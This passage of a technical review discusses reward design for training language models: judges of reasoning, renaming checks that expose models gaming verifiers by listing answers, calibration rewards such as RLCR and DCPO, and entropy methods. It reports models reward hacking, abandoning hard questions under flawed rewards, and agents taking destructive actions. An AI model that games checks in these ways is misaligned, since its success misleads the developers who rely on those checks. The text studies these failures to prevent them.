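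These patterns almost never appeared naturally, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the policy to produce them, and all their runs used one small policy. Their finding may still be a useful guide to judges of reasoning, because policies produce flawed derivations without such fine-tuning. A judge that misses 9% of flaws overall might miss nearly all flaws of one type. If 10% of rollouts contain that type and reach the right answer, about 25 of every 256 would get full reward from the first training step. A low average error rate is therefore weak protection against rewarding flawed reasoning, and a test of the judge should use the policy's own solutions and measure the error rate for each type of flaw.

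### Checks that need no judge

Testing one method on several cases removes the need for a judge. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of trains and must write a rule for which ones go east. A proper rule might be that trains with a red car go east. But a model can also pass an ordinary check by listing the answer for each train, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west."

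To catch this, a program renames every train and car and tests the same rule again. The red-car rule still works, but the list fails because no train is named train 0 anymore. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a model in the same way except for the check. The gap between the reward and performance on renamed puzzles began to grow partway through training with the ordinary check, but stayed near zero throughout with the renaming check.

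Renaming is easy, but it exposes only methods that depend on names. If every eastbound train in the puzzle happens to have a red car, a rule that identifies eastbound trains by their red cars passes both the original and renamed versions, so catching the coincidence requires testing the rule on new trains.

Testing a method on new cases can filter out most lucky successes. In the earlier example, 10% of rollouts were sound and passed 90% of the time, while the rest passed 20% of the time, so two thirds of successes were lucky. A judge that catches 91% of flawed solutions and never flags a sound one would cut the lucky share of fully rewarded successes to about 15%. Requiring each method to pass on four cases would cut it to about 2%, if lucky passes are independent across cases. But only 7% of rollouts would then pass, down from 27%, and 57% of groups of eight would contain no success to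 learn from, up from 8%.

This test also needs an output that a program can rerun on a different problem, such as a rule or a piece of code. A written solution that ends in "55" can't be rerun, so the model would have to solve each variant from scratch, possibly by a different method, and someone would have to supply variants with known answers. A judge takes more compute to run and is easier to fool, but it can read any written solution.

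A program can sometimes check an agent's actions, without a model judge like the one that penalised needless searches in *Spurious Tool Use*. *RLVP* (2026) combines an outcome reward with penalties for actions that break a rule. Across five random seeds, agents trained this way took a sixth as many destructive actions as agents trained on outcomes alone and issued more productive commands. Its guidelines call for a concrete action to penalise, so the method can't penalise a flaw that exists only in the agent's reasoning.

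## Trials of methods that preserve doubt

A grader that checks a model's reasoning can take away the reward for a coincidental success. Calibration rewards keep that reward and add another for accurately stating how likely the answer is to be right. They discourage overconfidence in a lucky method if it sometimes fails in training, but can make the model more certain of the method if it never does.

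### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models with RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

reward = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score. At full confidence, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. At zero confidence, both earn 0.

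If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

A guess that is right 30% of the time therefore receives an average reward of 0.09 if the model states a confidence of 0.3, and −0.40 if it states a confidence of 1. With an ordinary outcome reward, the same guess averages 0.30 at any stated confidence.

Damani and colleagues prove that, for any given answer, this reward is highest when the stated confidence is p. They also prove that, among answers stated with accurate confidence, the one most likely to be right gets the highest reward. Both results follow from the formula, since the second term is zero at q = p and leaves p², which grows with p.

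They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. The table compares three versions of the model on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
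|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| After outcome training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| After RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary outcome training lowered ECE on HotpotQA, the task it trained on, and raised it on other tasks, but stated confidence probably rose on both. If a model is overconfident in every confidence band, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That sum rose from about 0.93 to 1.00 with outcome training, both on HotpotQA and on the other tasks. ECE fell on HotpotQA because accuracy rose much more than confidence did.

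The outcome-trained model's confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.50, compared with 0.69 after RLCR.

RLCR also changed the prompt to ask the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, but this change accounts for little of the gain. On HotpotQA, the outcome-trained model still had an ECE of 0.34 when it wrote such an analysis, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without one.

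In mathematics, ECE was 0.26 after outcome training and 0.10 after RLCR, with almost the same accuracy. But outside the training task, when the RLCR model gave several contradictory answers to one question, the confidence levels it assigned them often added up to more than 1.

### When doubt pays too well

Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score. If the logarithmic score is combined with a bonus of 1 for correctness, a right answer gets 1 + ln q and a wrong one gets ln(1 − q), where q is the model's stated confidence. At a confidence of 0.01, a right answer scores about −3.6 and a wrong one about −0.01, so the model does better by being wrong. No fixed bonus can prevent this, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero. A guess that is right 30% of the time scores −0.31 on average even if the model states 30% confidence, while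 a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence scores about 0.

Tan, Lin and colleagues show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026) that a bounded rule can also fail if its weight is too large. If an answer's stated confidence equals its probability p of being correct, doubling the Brier term makes its expected reward p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several rewards on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Bereket and Leskovec had found to distort stated probabilities. The table shows accuracy by difficulty.

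| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The doubled Brier score cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as we would expect if the model gave up on the questions it was least likely to get right. Some models trained with flawed rewards answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. The doubled score reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but by less than half a percentage point on another. The theory identifies a bad incentive but does not predict whether it will change the model's behavior in a given training run.

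With an abstention reward, a model can openly decline to answer. In a scheme that Tan and colleagues take from Adam Kalai and colleagues, a right answer receives 1, abstaining receives 0 and a wrong answer receives −t/(1 − t). Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer receives −3, and a guess that is right 30% of the time has an expected reward of −1.8. A guess that happens to be right still gets the highest reward in its group, so only the penalties for wrong guesses discourage guessing.

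Tan and colleagues prove that abstention and confidence rewards are closely related. Stating a confidence of 0.6 is like answering at every threshold up to 0.6 and abstaining at every higher one. RLCR's reward is the sum of the abstention rewards over all thresholds t, each weighted by 2(1 − t).

The analysis of abstention is theoretical, and training can overshoot the intended threshold. In two of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs, the model ended up abstaining on nearly every problem.

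RLCR penalises overconfidence and underconfidence equally, but a reward can also penalise overconfidence more. Tan and colleagues tested a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. If an answer is right 70% of the time, stating 90% instead of 70% lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while stating 50% lowers it by only 0.05. Models trained with rewards of this kind were generally less overconfident. However, on one mathematics dataset, accuracy on easy problems was 33% with this reward, compared with 53% for training on correctness alone, even though in theory the reward gives no incentive to answer wrongly.

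### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

RLCR applies one reward to the whole rollout, so a badly chosen confidence can lower the reward for good reasoning. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are correct, but seven state a confidence of 0.9 and one states 0.2. The seven each receive a reward of 0.99, and the eighth receives 0.36. The eighth rollout therefore has a negative advantage, and the update makes both its correct reasoning and its low confidence less likely.

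Ma and colleagues argue that this conflict is general. In an overconfident model, they prove, the direction that improves accuracy partly opposes the one that improves calibration, provided that confidence tends to be higher on right answers. Their method, DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization), calculates two advantages. One depends on correctness and applies only to the reasoning and answer. The other applies only to the stated confidence and depends on its distance from a target:

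target = λ × pass rate of the group + (1 − λ) × a

Including the pass rate in the target reduces the confidence that training teaches for lucky successes. With λ at 0.5, a rollout that is the only one of eight to pass has a target of 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 0.56, so the model learns moderate confidence in that answer rather than certainty. But if all eight pass, the target is 1.

On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B had these averages:

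| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

Most of DCPO's advantage over RLCR here is in accuracy, but other groups disagree about whether RLCR lowers accuracy at all. Damani and colleagues found a loss of about one point on HotpotQA. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a gain of about one point over outcome training in mathematics. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a loss of 2.4 points. They also found that DCPO's ECE in mathematics was 0.217, slightly worse than GRPO's 0.199. Accuracy and calibration may conflict in a single update, but the effect on a whole run seems to depend on the set-up.

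Tan and colleagues also object that DCPO's reward is not a proper scoring rule, because it uses the absolute distance from the target instead of the squared distance. Suppose 70% of the rollouts on a problem pass and the model can't distinguish them from those that fail. With λ at 0.5, the target is 0.85 for those that pass and 0.35 for the rest. The average absolute distance is smallest at a stated confidence of 0.85, while the average squared distance is smallest at the correct 0.70. DCPO's reward can therefore favour overconfidence in answers that are usually right.

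### Confidence that starts too narrow

A calibration reward can only act on confidence values that the model states. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three models before training them with such a reward and found that fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong. They prove that training adjusts each value in proportion to how often the model states it, as it does for rare methods in the bandit proofs.

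Suppose an answer is right 30% of the time, and the model states full confidence in 99% of its rollouts and 30% confidence in the other 1%. The expected Brier reward is −0.70 at full confidence and −0.21 at 30%, and the average across all rollouts is about −0.695. The push towards 30% is the share of rollouts that state it multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average, which is 0.01 × (−0.21 + 0.695) ≈ 0.005. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be about 0.12, or 25 times as strong.

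This may be why RLCR improved ECE in the experiment but did not improve AUROC during training. The model shifted among a few confidence values it used often, which corrected its average confidence but did not help it separate right answers from wrong ones.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a training step before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and software replaces the confidence it stated in each answer with the average of the question's pass rate and that answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The researchers then select an equal number of examples for each confidence value and train the model on them, but it learns to imitate the reasoning only where the answer was right. A lucky solution still counts as an example of good reasoning, although a low pass rate reduces the confidence attached to it.

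Wang and colleagues tested five calibration methods, and starting from CalibSFT improved ECE and AUROC for all of them. With RLCR, accuracy rose slightly and ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 in mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other tasks, where calibration remained poor.

### Reading confidence from the model

Fan and colleagues avoid stated numbers. They reserve two tokens, H for high and L for low, and calculate

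confidence = probability of H ÷ (probability of H + probability of L)

If H has a probability of 0.06 and L has 0.02, the confidence is 0.75. The model doesn't have to sample a number, so training can adjust the confidence directly towards a target like DCPO's. The method, called CREDO, also distinguishes much more finely between levels of confidence. In mathematics, a user could set 372 effective thresholds for accepting answers, compared with 15 for RLCR. When the user kept only the most confident half of the answers, 98.6% were right, against 95.2% for RLCR and 92.7% for GRPO.

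Some of this calibration carried over to a new domain. Models trained on programming and tested on mathematics had an ECE of 0.117 with CREDO, 0.170 with RLCR and 0.335 with GRPO.

One part of CREDO could strengthen lucky successes, though. It gives more weight to rollouts whose result differs from the model's confidence, on the reasoning that surprises are informative. The weight is

1 + κ × (gap between confidence and result − average gap in the group)

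If one of eight rollouts passes and the model's confidence is 0.125 in each, a κ of 0.5 gives the passing rollout a weight of about 1.33, which raises its advantage from +2.65 to about +3.5. The increase is useful if the model has found a sound method it didn't yet trust, but harmful if it guessed and its low confidence was right. In one run, removing the weighting lowered accuracy in mathematics from 75.3% to 72.1%, so learning more from surprising results seems to have helped on average, though accuracy doesn't measure how many of the surprising passes were lucky.

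### Heavier penalties for confident errors

Xu and colleagues leave successes alone and penalise some failures more. Their method, ACE, uses the confidence shift c, which measures how much training has raised a wrong rollout's probability. At the default setting it multiplies the rollout's negative advantage by

1 + ln(1 + e^c)

The factor is 3.13 at c = 2, 1.69 at c = 0 and 1.05 at c = −3. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised Pass@32 from 91.3% to 94.3% on MATH-500 and from 33.7% to 36.4% on AIME 2025.

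Part of the gain may have little to do with confidence. In practice, Xu and colleagues average c over the tokens in a rollout, which makes it small. If a 500-token solution has become twice as probable, c is only 0.0014 and the factor is still about 1.69. Many errors therefore get nearly the same extra penalty. A variant that added no extra penalty when c was zero or negative reached 93.1% on MATH-500, so penalising only the errors that had become more probable kept 1.8 points of the 3.0-point gain.

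ACE can weaken a method that worked by coincidence only on problems where the method fails, because a lucky success keeps its ordinary advantage. The researchers measured whether at least one of several answers was right, not whether the model's stated confidence was accurate.

### Keeping variety

Other methods are meant to prevent entropy collapse. The simplest adds an entropy bonus to the training objective, but the right strength for the bonus is hard to find. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a bonus that was only slightly too strong. By step 40, the model was spreading its probability almost evenly over its whole vocabulary and producing meaningless text.

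Their alternative, SIREN, measures entropy only over the plausible next tokens and only at the positions where the model is most uncertain, such as the start of a new line of reasoning. It is also designed to keep entropy near its starting level instead of raising it as far as possible. With majority voting, SIREN averaged 54.6% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.2% for the simple bonus and 48.7% for Dr. GRPO.

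Jin and colleagues instead adjust how much the model learns from success, since they had traced entropy collapse to tokens with positive advantages. In one version, the weight on those tokens starts at zero, then rises by 0.05 at each step when entropy is above 0.2 and falls by the same amount when it is below. Qwen2.5-Math-7B ended with an entropy of 0.187, compared with 0.018 under ordinary GRPO, and its average accuracy was slightly higher (45.7% against 45.0%). The method lowers the weight of sound and lucky successes equally.

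This kind of variety differs from doubt because an entropy bonus depends only on how widely the policy spreads its choices, not on whether any of them is right. The model that produced meaningless text had very high entropy, but its entropy did not indicate which answers were likely to be wrong. Jin and colleagues also found that a model's entropy on the text of a question was only weakly related to whether it then answered correctly.

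Methods that equalise probability across correct solutions, as Lochab and colleagues propose, check whether an answer is correct but not whether the reasoning behind it is sound. Suppose 90% of a model's correct rollouts on a problem use a sound method and the other 10% succeed by a coincidence. Equalising the two would raise the coincidence's share to 50%. If the proportions were reversed, it would raise the sound method's share to 50% instead. Guu and colleagues' equal weighting likewise helped in one puzzle world and hurt in another.

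Sampling varied strategies can still make a mistaken habit easier to correct, because GRPO can reinforce a sound alternative only if the policy samples it. The model doesn't need to have been uncertain about the habit beforehand, but training must include a case where the habit fails.

### When the coincidence never fails

All of these calibration methods score confidence on the problem the model has just answered. If a coincidental method always gives the right answer on that problem, as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 does, p is 1 and RLCR's expected reward is highest at full confidence.

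RLCR can make the model more certain in cases where ordinary outcome training would not. Suppose all eight rollouts cancel the sixes, seven with full confidence and one with a confidence of 0.3. An outcome reward gives each of them 1, so every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. RLCR gives the doubtful rollout 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Under GRPO's formula, that rollout has an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others has +0.38, so training discourages the only rollout that expressed doubt.

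The other calibration targets have the same limit. The targets in DCPO and CREDO are 1 whenever every rollout in the group passes. CalibSFT also assigns full confidence to every answer on a question that the model always gets right. Of Wang and colleagues' original targets, 61% were exactly 0 or 1 because the 50 answers to the question were either all right or all wrong.

Full confidence is correct for the training problem itself, since the answer really is 1/4. Damani and colleagues note that once a model has given an answer, that answer is either right or wrong, and any remaining uncertainty comes from what the model doesn't know or can't work out. Their reward scores the model's confidence that its answer is right, not that its method would work again. Full confidence does harm if the model carries it over to problems where the method fails.

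The amount of overconfidence then depends on the training set. Suppose a method works in 20% of the cases the intended task covers, and the model can't tell in advance which ones.

| Training problems on which the method works | Confidence that RLCR rewards most | Overconfidence on the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 80 points |
| 60% | 60% | 40 points |
| 20% | 20% | None |

A model trained with RLCR on HotpotQA had an expected calibration error of 0.03 on that task and 0.21 on others, so good calibration in training does not guarantee good calibration elsewhere. The tasks differ in many ways, so this result does not directly test the effect of coincidence.

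Reading confidence from somewhere other than the model's text has the same limit. Damani and colleagues trained a probe on the outcome-trained model's activations to predict which of its answers were right. The probe's ECE was 0.10 on HotpotQA and 0.38 on the other tasks. If a strategy that worked by coincidence never failed on the training problems, a probe trained on those results has no examples of it failing. A judge that checks the reasoning can flag an invalid step even when the answer is always right, but it also makes mistakes.

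### Doubt about the task itself

Another approach treats a small training set as a reason for doubt, even when the model succeeds on all of it. Dibya Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, point out that many tasks can fit the same training cases, so when a new case arrives, the agent is in effect uncertain which task it faces. They call this an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe everything that matters, and here it can't observe which task it has been given.

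In one of their examples, an agent sees a picture and guesses what it shows until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. In training, the agent can learn every label and always be right the first time, so it gets no practice in what to do after a wrong guess. Suppose a new picture has a 60% probability of being a shirt and a 40% probability of being a coat, and the game ends after 20 guesses. An agent that always repeats "shirt" loses 8 points on average, while one that switches to "coat" after a failure loses 0.4. Both policies can be perfect on the training pictures, so the training reward does not favor the one that allows for error.

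Ghosh and colleagues approximate this kind of doubt by training several policies on different subsets of the training cases and combining them at test time. A penalty keeps the policies from drifting too far apart. Disagreement among such policies can expose a coincidence that sometimes fails in training. If five of 100 training cases contradict the coincidence and each policy trains on a random 25, about 23% of the policies train on no contradicting case. Those policies may rely on the coincidence in new cases while the others do not. If no training case contradicts it, all the policies can learn the same coincidence, and they would disagree only if some happened to learn a different rule.

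The missing evidence can come only from cases where the coincidence can fail. A developer could test a finished model on such cases, keeping them out of training, and compare its confidence with its accuracy. A developer could also use cases of this kind to calculate the reward during training. If the model writes a rule or a program, software can run it on varied cases and score the model's stated confidence against the results. For the method that works in 20% of cases, the Brier score would then be best at a confidence of 0.2, even if the method worked on the original problem.

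The number of test cases limits how much doubt they can justifiably remove. If a method passes 59 cases drawn independently from the intended task, its failure rate is unlikely to be above 5%, because a method that failed 5% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 59.
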